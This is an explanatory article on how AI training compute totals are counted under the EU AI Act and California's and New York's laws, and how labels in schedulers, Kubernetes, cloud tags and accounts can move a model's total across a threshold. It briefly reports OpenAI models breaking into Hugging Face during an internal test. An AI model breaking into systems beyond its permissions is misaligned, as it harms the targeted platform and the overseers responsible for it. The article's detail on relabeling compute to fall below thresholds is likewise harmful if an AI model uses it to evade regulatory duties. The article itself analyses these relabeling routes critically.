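# Booking AI training compute as research, evaluation or inference

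## What a training compute total is and why labels decide it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to produce an AI model. Developers estimate it for their large models, and laws in the European Union and several US states impose duties on developers whose models exceed a set number of operations. No instrument measures the total directly, so somebody has to decide which of a company's computing jobs to count. Some jobs train the model, while others try out ideas, check results or answer customers. The company's label for a job, such as research, evaluation or inference (running a trained model to produce output), can determine whether it is counted.

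### Operations, chips and utilization

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as multiplications and additions. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper on why regulators use compute totals, Heim and Koessler (2024) warn against confusing the number of operations with a computer's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. Their example is Nvidia's A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations per second. At that rate, it performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

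Chips of this kind are accelerators, built for the arithmetic that AI models need. Companies account for them in chip-hours. A chip-hour is one accelerator reserved for one hour, whether busy or idle. No accelerator sustains its peak rate, because it spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or for an earlier step to finish. Utilization is the share of the peak rate that a job achieves. It is usually 20% to 60% for training language models, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that shares its title with the earlier paper.

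Converting chip-hours into FLOP requires an assumption about utilization. Nvidia's H100 has a peak rate close to 10^15 FLOP per second, so at 40% utilization it performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, and 10^26 takes about 70 million. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, the size Elon Musk's xAI reached in July 2024, would take about 29 days to perform 10^26 FLOP.

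### From experiments to serving

Before the training run that produces a named model, companies run experiments at various scales, generate synthetic data (text written by models for other models to learn from) and train models that they never release (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*).

Next, in pretraining, the model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, after each batch of predictions. Post-training follows and includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs called rollouts, a program or another model scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the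 frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as the stage where Anthropic's models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Developers also evaluate the model on test questions, and finally they serve it to customers.

Other work feeds into these stages but doesn't train the model itself. The research group Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy team highlight distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, as well as synthetic data and reward models, separate models that score rollouts. All of these can take a lot of compute, and the usual sum of pretraining and post-training leaves out much of it.

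Much of this work is hard to tell apart by its arithmetic. Training on a piece of text takes a forward pass, which runs the model, and a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change. Serving a customer, testing the model, writing synthetic data with it and producing rollouts take only forward passes. A chip does much the same computation whether it generates an answer for a paying user or for the next model to learn from, and the difference is where the output goes.

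A few years ago, how a company labeled its compute would have had little effect on the total. According to Epoch AI, pretraining accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators count only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1%, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of outside a small robotics model. That advice soon became outdated as post-training grew. Erben and colleagues put post-training at about 20% of the compute budget of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and Epoch AI reported that compute for the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models was growing about tenfold every three to five months. As the share outside pretraining grows, the total depends more on how a company labels that compute.

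### Two ways of estimating the total

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two standard estimates and leave the choice to the developer. The hardware estimate starts from the machines:

**C = N × L × H × U**

Here C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak rate of one chip and U the utilization. In the annex, the European Commission (2025) applies the formula to an unnamed language model with one billion parameters, whose developer reported 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. With a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed utilization of 50%, the training compute is 370,000 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.5, or about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP (the Commission gives 6.5 × 10^23).

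The parameter estimate starts from the model instead:

**C ≈ 6 × P × D**

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token, with two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. Another of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, so its total is 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, Erben and colleagues advise counting only the active ones.

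Erben and colleagues found that the two methods' estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average across the 23 models that have both. The Commission accepts any method the developer judges accurate to within 30%, provided the developer documents its assumptions.

Labeling is a bigger problem than imprecision, because both formulas count only what somebody has labeled as training. In the hardware formula, N and L describe the chips and hours of jobs with that label. In the parameter formula, D is the number of tokens counted as training tokens. The parameter formula leaves out text that a model generated along the way unless the developer adds it separately, at about two operations per parameter per token. Erben and colleagues want developers to report both estimates, so that a wide gap between them can flag possible undercounting. This works when a job is missing from one estimate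 but not when it is missing from both, because the two figures then fall together and still agree.

### Why 10^25 and 10^26 matter

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that the model will reach it. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft and attack. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026.

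California and New York set their threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, according to Rijo's *Explaining frontier model* (2026). Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, the most capable ones, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In California, developers above the threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue have extra duties, including publishing a safety framework. When California's law was new, WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025) noted that few companies had publicly said they had crossed 10^26.

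In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) relayed a clarification posted on Twitter that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning. Without that clarification, a reader could have taken the figure to cover pretraining alone.

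In the same statement, reported by IT之家, McCandlish said Anthropic has recommended since June that regulators lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25. OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test in July, and McCandlish blamed reliance on the 10^26 threshold for leaving the break-in outside regulation. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) found instead that the break-in arguably fell outside the three state laws' shared definition of a reportable incident, however much compute the models had taken. Their explanation looks stronger, and it shows that a compute total decides who is covered but not everything that coverage requires.

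### The total as a sum over labels

Suppose that a company runs jobs j = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and that job j performs C(j) operations. Then:

**Computation performed = sum of C(j) over all jobs**

**Reported total = sum of C(j) over the jobs labeled "training"**

Changing a job's label subtracts C(j) from the lower sum but doesn't change the upper sum, the work the chips did or the model's weights. The table shows this with invented numbers, in units of 10^25 FLOP, for a rule that counts everything except evaluation.

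| Job | Compute | Label in filing A | Label in filing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7.0 | Training | Training |
| Writing synthetic data | 1.0 | Training | Research |
| Reinforcement learning, rollouts | 0.8 | Training | Inference |
| Reinforcement learning, weight updates | 2.4 | Training | Training |
| Evaluation | 0.3 | Evaluation | Evaluation |
| **Computation performed** | | **11.5** | **11.5** |
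| **Reported total** | | **11.2** | **9.4** |

Filing A reports 1.12 × 10^26 FLOP for the model, which is above the threshold in California and New York, while Filing B reports 9.4 × 10^25, which is below it. Filing B's total is 16% lower. That difference is well within the 30% margin the Commission allows and smaller than the usual gap between the two estimation methods, so an outsider with a rough independent estimate could not tell which filing was right.

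A shift of this size matters only when a model's total is near a threshold, though. Both filings are far above the EU's 10^25, and a model at 5 × 10^26 would have to lose four-fifths of its total to fall to the American threshold. Erben and colleagues similarly argue that thresholds work on the scale of factors of ten and that small omissions are acceptable. Outsiders can't easily tell how many models are close enough to a threshold for labels to matter, since most laboratories keep their totals secret for competitive reasons.

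A company's categories don't have to match a regulator's either. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that every AI company log each workload with its chip-hours and a type: R&D, external inference, internal inference or monitoring. In their sample log, a training script and an evaluation script both have the type R&D. That may suit their purpose, which is to slow AI development by limiting its share of compute, but nobody could calculate a legal training total from that column. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also includes a breakdown of the company's compute, using categories the company chose.

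### Relabeling, misfiling and permitted exclusion

A job that helped build a model can be missing from the reported total for quite different reasons.

*Deliberate relabeling* means filing computation under a category outside the total while knowing that the rule counts it as training. *Honest misfiling* lowers the total in the same way, but the person doesn't realize that the rule counts the computation. For example, an engineer might launch a data-generation job from the evaluation team's account because that team has spare chips, and whoever later adds up the training jobs misses it. A *permitted exclusion* is computation that the rule lets the developer leave out. The Commission's guidelines, for instance, do not require developers to count evaluations, the training of reward models, or exploratory research that improves a model only through what the staff learned from it.

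Whether a developer may leave compute out of the total depends on the jurisdiction's rule. The EU counts compute used to generate synthetic data that the developer keeps private, including discarded samples. According to Epoch AI, the 2023 US executive order, which is no longer in force, did not count synthetic data generation. Experts also disagree about what the rule should be. Erben and colleagues would exclude experimental branches that a developer abandons, while *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) calls for counting all the compute a project uses, item by item, with exceptions such as work done only to reduce risks to society. A developer that excludes abandoned branches where the law allows it has not relabeled any compute.

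A developer can also change how it trains so that more of the work actually falls into an exempt category. Erben and colleagues expect any fixed definition to encourage this. The reported total then drops even though every label is accurate. An auditor would have no false entry to find, so the remedy is a better rule.

Telling relabeling from misfiling is harder, because the two can leave identical records. Logs may show that a job's output went into the model, but they will seldom show what the person who chose the label knew. To find that out, an investigator would need internal messages, written instructions or testimony.

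Searches of web and news coverage up to early December 2026 found no confirmed case of an AI developer deliberately relabeling training compute, and no public accusation that one had underreported its total. The nearest allegation concerns risk assessments rather than compute. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI may have broken California's law by releasing models without risk assessments it had committed to publish (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Fortune). The lack of cases is only weak evidence that relabeling does not occur, because most developers publish no total for outsiders to check and the Commission had been able to enforce the EU rules for only four months.

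## What the rules count as training compute

A company can relabel a job only if some rule counts that job as training. In late 2026 the main rules are the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The EU has a detailed annex on what to count, while California and New York both use the same single sentence.

### The EU's general rule and its exceptions

The AI Act's threshold applies to the "cumulative" computation used for training. Recital 111, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble, extends this to activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", with pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. The European Commission supplied the details in the annex to its July 2025 guidelines. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission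 bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

For the 10^25 FLOP threshold, developers should generally count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. For the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which helps decide whether a model is general-purpose, they count only the compute that directly contributed to updating the parameters, so one model can have two correct totals.

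In the Commission's example of its rule on private synthetic data, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The compute used to generate all 100 counts, because the developer needed them to find the 10. If a developer merges existing models or starts from existing weights, the compute used to train those models or weights counts too.

The annex exempts evaluations, reward models and research that only taught the staff something. It also exempts compute used for generating publicly accessible synthetic data, training a teacher (the larger model in distillation), and recomputing intermediate results to save memory. The exemption for teachers covers only their training. When a teacher generates private text to train its student, those forward passes fall under the rule on synthetic data.

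Some of these distinctions are hard to apply. Discarded samples count, but failed experiments in data generation don't, provided the developer throws the results away. Suppose a developer generates ten batches of 100 samples and trains on one batch. If it ran the batches as a single job, it filtered 1,000 samples down to 100, and all the compute counts. If it ran them as ten experiments, it can argue that nine failed and exclude nine-tenths of the compute, even though the chips did the same work.

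The research exemption has a similar weakness. It covers compute that helps the model "only through lessons learnt by humans", so fifty small runs are exempt if an engineer reads the results and picks a setting for the big run. If an AI agent reads the results and picks the setting itself, the exemption arguably no longer applies, because no human has learned anything.

If a training run fails and the engineers start again from scratch, the run is exempt because they keep only what they learned from it. If they go back to a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through, the compute up to that point counts because it contributed to the final model. The annex doesn't specify whether the failed run's steps after the checkpoint count.

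Developers should estimate total training compute before the large pretraining run begins and keep tracking it afterward. Any later changes the developer makes, even after release, count as part of the same model. Another company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

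When a model reaches the threshold, the developer must send the Commission its estimate to two significant figures, with a description of the method. Because the rules permit an error of 30%, a developer that honestly estimates 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP may have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The same is possible for any estimate above about 7.7 × 10^24. The margin allows for uncertain measurements and doesn't entitle developers to leave out a category of work.

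These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but developers have until August 2, 2027 to make models that were already on the market comply. The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26 because they thought the current level would cover too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

### The sentence that California and New York share

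Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Its only sentence on counting requires developers to include the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" to a preceding foundation model.

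The statute does not mention synthetic data, teacher models, failed runs or evaluation, and it sets no estimation method or margin of error. It lists what the total "shall include", so the list reads as a minimum, and a court could add to it.

California also doesn't require developers to file a total for training compute. The report that a developer must publish with a new frontier model covers details such as its release date, languages and intended uses, but not its compute. Each developer therefore works out for itself whether it has passed 10^26 operations. If a developer relabels compute to get below that threshold, an inspector would find no false figure, only that the developer hadn't published a safety framework or a report.

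The definition may change soon. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update it, and must consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered. In November 2026 the state also released next steps on mandatory safety standards, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

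New York's RAISE Act, as Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, covered models that had both used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. On March 27, 2026, she signed an amendment that replaced the whole text (date from AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*, 2026). The new definition, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has no cost test and matches California's almost word for word.

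The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers can already register with the state, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported. Under the statute, they report their owners, addresses and contacts but no compute total. The new state office can require further information, so New York could ask for a compute figure without a new law. False information in a registration costs the developer $1,000 a day until it is corrected.

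### Activities against the rules

The table applies the rules to the kinds of work that are most often borderline. The Commission's annex doesn't mention rollouts by name, so the entry for rollouts is based on the general rule and the treatment of private synthetic data.

| Activity | EU guidelines | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Failed training run | Excluded, except work up to a reused checkpoint | Unclear |
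| Scaling experiments | Excluded if only staff learned from them | Unclear, probably excluded |
| Private synthetic data, used | Counted | Unclear |
| Private synthetic data, discarded | Counted, unless the whole experiment failed | Unclear |
| Training a teacher model | Excluded | Unclear, probably excluded |
| Rollouts | Counted | Counted, as part of reinforcement learning |
| Training a reward model | Excluded | Unclear |
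| Evaluation | Excluded if purely diagnostic | Unclear, probably excluded |

The state laws concern the computing power used to train a particular model. Scaling experiments and teacher training produce other models, and evaluation trains nothing, so a developer has good grounds to leave out all three. Synthetic data is less clear. A developer could compare it to text bought from a publisher, whose production nobody counts, while a regulator could reply that generating the data was a step in training the model. Training a reward model could count as "computing for" reinforcement learning or as training a separate model.

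### The case for counting everything

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Stephen Casper, Luke Bailey and Tim Schreier propose counting all the compute a developer uses on the way to the finished system, even if the work was not strictly necessary or took place far from the final run. They expect developers to exploit narrower definitions. A developer that wants a low total will look for work it can move outside the count, such as preparing data, training teacher models and trying out versions that it later drops. If the rule covers only the end-to-end training of the final model, the developer can omit a substantial part of the compute it took to build that model.

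The main example is DeepSeek's V3, which the Chinese company made partly by distilling a stronger model, R1. The widely quoted $6 million budget for V3 leaves out the cost of training R1. That figure was publicity rather than a legal filing, so the example shows how a narrow count can mislead, but not that anyone has gamed a compute threshold.

The same gap exists in EU law. Casper and his co-authors credited the Commission's draft guidelines with counting teacher models, but the final annex exempts their training. A company could train a very large model, keep it in-house and sell a distilled student that stays below 10^25. This would achieve less in California, because a teacher above 10^26 is itself a frontier model even if the company never releases it. The company would remain a frontier developer, although it would not have to report on the student.

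Casper and his co-authors would exempt resources that anyone can get for free, but suggest counting any that the developer itself released shortly before the project, for instance within six months. The Commission's exemption for public synthetic data has no such condition, so a developer could publish a dataset it generated and leave out the compute used to generate it, though its competitors could then use the data too.

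They also want separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which would trigger the duties. New York's original test required both, so a developer could avoid the duties by staying under one of them.

If all compute counts, it is hard to decide which model to count it toward. An experiment on learning rates may inform five later models. If the developer counts the whole experiment toward each of them, the totals add up to more compute than it used. If it divides the experiment among them, it chooses the shares, which gives it a new way to lower a model's total. The paper treats some ambiguity as inevitable and relies on itemized reports to expose it. The choice affects a lot of compute, since Denain and Wu found that final training runs account for a minority of companies' spending on R&D compute.

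### The industry's narrower count

The 2024 guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, counts less compute. According to *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, a developer following the guidance can train a model on a teacher model's outputs without counting the compute used to train the teacher.

Erben and colleagues based their guidance on the Forum's, and they give reasons for a narrow count. They see a discarded branch as contributing to the field's general progress rather than to one model, much like a lesson from somebody else's published work. Regulators use compute as a proxy for a model's capabilities, and a discarded branch adds nothing to the final model's weights. A narrow count is also easier to record and to compare between companies. However, they judged that the Forum's guidance needed additions to cover what the AI Act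 means by "cumulative".

Neither side is neutral. The Forum's members would have to comply with the rules. Schreier works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI and funded Casper and Bailey through one of its fellowships.

The narrow count is probably the better guide to capability, because two identical models get the same total even if one company wasted more compute developing its model. Its weakness is that it excludes abandoned branches, which gives a developer a reason to call a branch abandoned even if some of its data or weights went into the final model. Only a record of where the files went would disprove that claim.

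### Why the Joint Research Centre study starts from inclusion

Erben and colleagues advise regulators to count computation by default instead of listing which techniques count, because methods change too fast for a list. They note that a year before writing, they would not have predicted that post-training would make up such a large share of DeepSeek-R1's training.

Casper and his co-authors would exempt safety work if it didn't also make the model more capable. One example in *Practical Principles* is fine-tuning a model to refuse criminal requests. Erben and colleagues are especially wary of this exemption because safety techniques often improve capabilities as well, and the two are hard to separate. Their objection is persuasive where relabeling is concerned, since an exemption based on purpose depends on how the developer labels its own jobs.

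The rules use two criteria instead of a list. Computation counts as training compute if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state.

One example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which learned by playing against itself. Searching for a good move took about 540 times as much compute as training on the result. The rules count the search as training compute because the positions it produced suited the program as it was at that moment and would have been much less useful to another program.

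The rules count only part of the compute used to train Tülu 405B, an open model from the research institute AllenAI, on preferences. Several models wrote answers to a set of prompts, another model rated them, and Tülu then learned to prefer the better answers. Anyone could reuse the answers and ratings, so producing them doesn't count. The training method also needed the probability that an earlier version of Tülu gave to each answer. Those probabilities are useless for any other model, so calculating them counts. Calculating them and running the training step took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, a tiny fraction of the model's total of 4 × 10^25.

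The test therefore excludes reusable synthetic data, the training of most auxiliary models and all discarded branches, which is more than "inclusion by default" suggests. The authors acknowledge that recital 111 mentions synthetic data generation, and the Commission followed the recital.

The proposed rules would also let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the authority asks for it. The developer behind Filing B, the hypothetical filing with a 16% lower total, could have certified the missing jobs as minor and still complied.

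### Aguirre's causal graph

The broadest definition comes from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay that calls for hard limits on AI compute. His definition covers the causal graph of a model's output, which includes every digital computation whose result could have changed that output, such as data preparation, training and fine-tuning. If another AI model produced some of the data, the graph continues back through that model. It stops where a human has made a significant change to the input.

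Under this definition, a company's label for its compute doesn't affect whether it counts as training compute. The graph includes rollouts, and it includes rejected samples because a different result could have led the developer to keep them. It also includes reward models and teacher models, and the training of both. An evaluation counts too if the developer used its scores to decide which checkpoint to release.

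Nobody could apply the definition literally, though. A web page written with a chatbot's help would add the chatbot's own training compute to the total, and the developer who downloads the page can't know how much that was. The human cutoff is also vague. An engineer who designs an experiment and interprets the results probably triggers it, but one who clicks "accept" on a recommended setting may not. And because developers use each generation of models to help build the next, the totals would keep growing until even a small new model exceeded any fixed threshold.

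In a narrower, workable version, a developer could count only its own jobs, adding each one whose data, weights or scores went into a job that already counts. This would include the compute used for teacher models, reward models and private data, but exclude jobs that contributed only what staff learned from them. It would require complete records of which job read which files, and none of the three laws requires developers to keep them.

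### Which relabelings break which rule

In the EU, a developer understates its training compute if it books rollouts or private data generation as inference, books the fine-tuning of a released model as product maintenance, or writes off rejected samples as waste. The breach is serious when the omission hides that the model has passed 10^25 FLOP, because the developer then fails to notify the Commission. The Commission can then designate the model as one with systemic risk on its own initiative and fine the developer.

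The same developer may book a teacher model's pretraining, a reward model's training or a series of scaling experiments as research, and a purely diagnostic test as evaluation. Those labels are accurate and the compute is exempt, but the labels become false if the developer reuses the work, for example by starting the final model from the weights of a "research" run or by training on answers saved from an "evaluation".

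In California, and in New York from January, a developer clearly breaches the law if it leaves out fine-tuning or reinforcement learning compute, falls below 10^26 operations as a result and then ignores the duties that apply above that threshold. Fines in California go up to $1 million per violation, while New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Booking the compute used to generate synthetic data as research is defensible under both statutes.

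The invented Filing B left out both synthetic data and rollouts. Even if a court agreed that the state laws don't count synthetic data, pretraining, rollouts and weight updates would still come to 1.02 × 10^26, just over the threshold. The developer's duties would then depend on whether "computing for" reinforcement learning includes the rollouts. It almost certainly does, since without them the model would have nothing to learn from.

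## How computing time gets its label inside a company

A developer works out its training compute from records it already keeps for other purposes, such as allocating chips, charging teams and preparing accounts. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found no generally accepted standard for compute accounting. Many large companies have built their own systems for tracking compute, and records can differ even between divisions of the same company. Financial accounting, by contrast, follows common principles that let investors compare firms.

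### An invented developer

The developer and all the numbers in this example are invented. It has 300,000 accelerators for 90 days, which gives it 648 million chip-hours. Each chip has a peak rate of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, or about 3.56 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. One of its models takes 120 million of those chip-hours:

| Work on the model | Chip-hours | Utilization | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
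| Pretraining | 75 million | 35% | 9.35 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning, weight updates | 5 million | 30% | 0.53 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning, rollouts | 40 million | 5% | 0.71 × 10^25 |
| **Total** | **120 million** | | **1.06 × 10^26** |

Utilization is low for rollouts because a model generates one token at a time, and the chips spend most of the hour waiting for data from memory. The other 528 million chip-hours go to customers, experiments, other models and idle time.

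If the developer books the rollouts as inference, the model's total falls to about 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the threshold in California and New York. The rollouts account for only 6% of the cluster's chip-hours, but a third of the chip-hours spent on this model and about 7% of its operations.

The example is deliberately close to the threshold. If pretraining ran at 36% utilization instead of 35%, the total would exceed 10^26 even without the rollouts. To bring the model under the threshold, the developer would have to leave out about five-sixths of the rollouts, which is more likely to happen through a rule or default setting that covers all of them than through one engineer's mistake.

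### The path of one chip-hour

Companies organize this differently, but one hour of rollouts on one chip would typically pass through these stages:

| Stage | Who sets the label | Why | Can it change later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity contract | Finance and purchasing staff | To secure chips at a price | By amending the contract |
| Allocation to a team | Managers | To divide scarce chips | Yes, for future use |
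| Scheduler account or queue | Cluster administrators | To control access and priority | Yes, for future jobs |
| Job | The engineer or program that submits it | To get the job running | Depends on the scheduler |
| Usage record | The scheduler, automatically | To record chips and time | Some fields |
| Internal charge | Finance or infrastructure staff | To bill teams' budgets | Often, by changing a rule |
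| Ledger entry | Accountants | To report costs by period and activity | By a correcting entry |
| Regulatory figure | Legal or compliance staff | To compare a model with a threshold | Yes, by counting again |

The contract rarely determines the label, because the same accelerators can train a model one day and serve customers the next. The allocation is more informative, but it describes a plan. If managers give the reinforcement learning team 20,000 chips and the team lends half of them to colleagues who test models, the allocation still lists all 20,000 under reinforcement learning. The first label attached to actual work is usually the one on the computing job.

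### Accounts and queues in Slurm

Slurm is an open-source scheduler, a program that decides which jobs run on which machines in a cluster. An engineer usually names an account when submitting a job, according to the manual for *sacctmgr*, Slurm's accounting tool. Accounts can form a tree, so a company might put "pretraining" and "rollouts" under the name of a model. Slurm links the account to a user, a cluster and sometimes a partition, a group of machines that works as a queue.

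The company decides what these names mean. *Accounting and Resource Limits*, by Slurm's developer SchedMD, explains that by default Slurm doesn't require a user to have a registered link to the account. An administrator can require one, but this check only confirms that the user may charge the account, not that a job charged to "evaluation" is an evaluation.

Jobs can also carry a second label, the workload characterization key (WCKey), which is free text and independent of the account. A company could use accounts for teams and keys for purposes, then add up all the rollouts regardless of which team ran them.

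The WCKey is easier to change after a job finishes than the account is. SchedMD's list of fields that a user or administrator can edit on a finished job includes comments and the WCKey but not the account. A company that relies on the WCKey to separate training from inference can therefore rename the key on old jobs with one command. Administrators can also overwrite the amount of a resource that a finished job used, which SchedMD warns permanently erases the original value.

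Some Slurm users also want to change the account on a completed job. Rundall (2023), in *change account on a job that has completed*, asked SchedMD for this feature on behalf of NCSA, a supercomputing center in Illinois. He wrote that its users sometimes picked the wrong account, or that the center had linked them to one by mistake. The center also wanted to move early jobs from test accounts to the production accounts that replaced them. SchedMD's support engineer replied that no mechanism existed, but that the company could build one as an enhancement. Changing the account in the database would then change what Slurm's reporting tools show for past jobs.

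The exchange shows that people do submit jobs under the wrong account and discover it long afterward, though it concerns a research center rather than an AI developer. Rundall wanted a command that would move all of one account's jobs to another at once. With such a command, an honest correction and a deliberate relabeling would look much the same unless the company recorded who made the change and why.

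Slurm's records can be incomplete even if nobody edits them. An administrator can set Slurm to store no job records, or to delete them after a set period, with the option of archiving them first. One of SchedMD's sample settings deletes records after 12 months. The EU's count for a model continues after release, so it can easily cover a longer period than a 12-month log. Slurm also doesn't track GPUs by default, although an AI developer would presumably turn that on, since it pays for the GPUs.

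### Labels in Kubernetes

Many companies run jobs on Kubernetes, a system for managing containers, which are software packages that can run on any machine in a cluster. An engineer can label a pod, a group of containers that run together, with pairs such as "purpose: training". According to Kubernetes' *Labels and Selectors*, labels don't directly mean anything to the core system, and users can add or change them at any time.

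Teams can change a Kubernetes label while a pod is running. This suits online services, where a team may want to redirect traffic by changing a label, but it makes labels poor evidence of what a job did months ago. Once a pod is deleted, its label is kept only if another program copied it, and the copy may show only the last of several values.

Cost-tracking programs do this copying. Kubecost, for example, groups costs by labels for teams, departments and products. If a pod's label conflicts with the label of its namespace, the larger group it belongs to, Kubecost uses the pod's. It lists work without the relevant label as unallocated.

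Suppose the invented developer labels the namespace "training", but its engineers launch rollouts with a template written for the customer-facing service, which labels every pod "inference". The pod label overrides the namespace label, so all 40 million chip-hours appear as inference. Nobody intended to lower the model's total, but it falls below the threshold, which can happen only because the whole category is mislabeled.

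### Tags on a cloud bill

If the developer rents its chips, the cloud provider keeps a separate set of records. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), a customer can attach tags to the machines and other things it rents. According to AWS, a tag doesn't appear in the cost reports until somebody activates it in the billing system, and a company with many accounts can do that only from its main management account.

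A tag on a machine covers everything the machine does. If the developer rents 10,000 chips under the tag "research" and runs its own scheduler on them, the bill will show research for months while the chips do pretraining, rollouts and evaluations. Someone who builds a compute total from the bill alone would count all of that time as research.

AWS's *Backfill cost allocation tags* describes how customers can change these reports for past months by applying a tag's current status to as much as a year of earlier costs. Activating a tag adds its values to the old reports, but only for months when the tag was on the machine. Deactivating it removes it from the reports for those months.

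The other way is to change a cost category, a rule that sorts every line of the bill into groups. A rule might put the projects "pretraining" and "rollouts" in a group named "model development". Since September 2022, AWS (2022) has let customers apply a new or edited rule retroactively, starting in any of the previous 12 months. In December, the invented developer could move "rollouts" to an "inference" group and apply the change from January. The project tag would still read "rollouts", but a manager who looks only at the groups would see rollouts counted as inference for the whole year.

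Companies need such features when they reorganize, and nothing in AWS's documentation suggests an improper use. But because of these features, a cost report printed today may not match one printed last month for the same period. The total is harder to change, because the report includes both tagged and untagged costs and has to match the bill.

### Shared and idle chips

Some chip-hours belong to no job. Slurm's reporting tool divides a cluster's time into allocated, down, planned maintenance, idle, and idle while a waiting job needs more room, according to SchedMD's manual for the tool, *sreport*. A chip that a team has reserved counts as allocated even when no job is running on it. Slurm splits that unused time evenly among the accounts that have access to the reservation, so an account's total can include hours in which its users ran nothing.

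For Kubernetes, OpenCost, a public specification for measuring costs, uses this equation:

**Total cluster cost = workload cost + idle cost + overhead**

A workload's cost is based on what it requested or what it used, whichever is greater. A job that reserves eight chips and keeps three busy is charged for eight. The company can then leave the idle and shared costs separate, or spread them among its teams evenly, by their share of consumption, or by a measure the company chooses. AWS's *Splitting charges within cost categories* describes similar rules for costs that have no single owner.

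These methods are reasonable for budgets but can distort a compute total. Suppose a tenth of the invented developer's chip-hours, 64.8 million, are idle, and the developer allocates them in proportion to use. The model used 120 million of the 583.2 million busy chip-hours, so it is assigned another 13.3 million. Multiplying all 133.3 million by the model's average utilization gives an estimate that is 11% too high, because no chip did any arithmetic in the extra hours.

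The reverse mistake is also easy to make. Chips wait during jobs as well as between them, and the utilization figure normally accounts for the waiting during jobs. If a developer subtracts those waiting hours from its chip-hours and then applies the same utilization figure, it deducts them twice.

### What the accounts measure

Accountants next convert the chip-hours into money. They mainly decide which period and activity to charge, and do not need to know which model the computing helped to build. A company that rents chips receives a bill, while one that owns them spreads the purchase price over their useful life as depreciation. Either way, it has to divide the cost among its activities, and the scheduler's chip-hours are an obvious basis for doing so.

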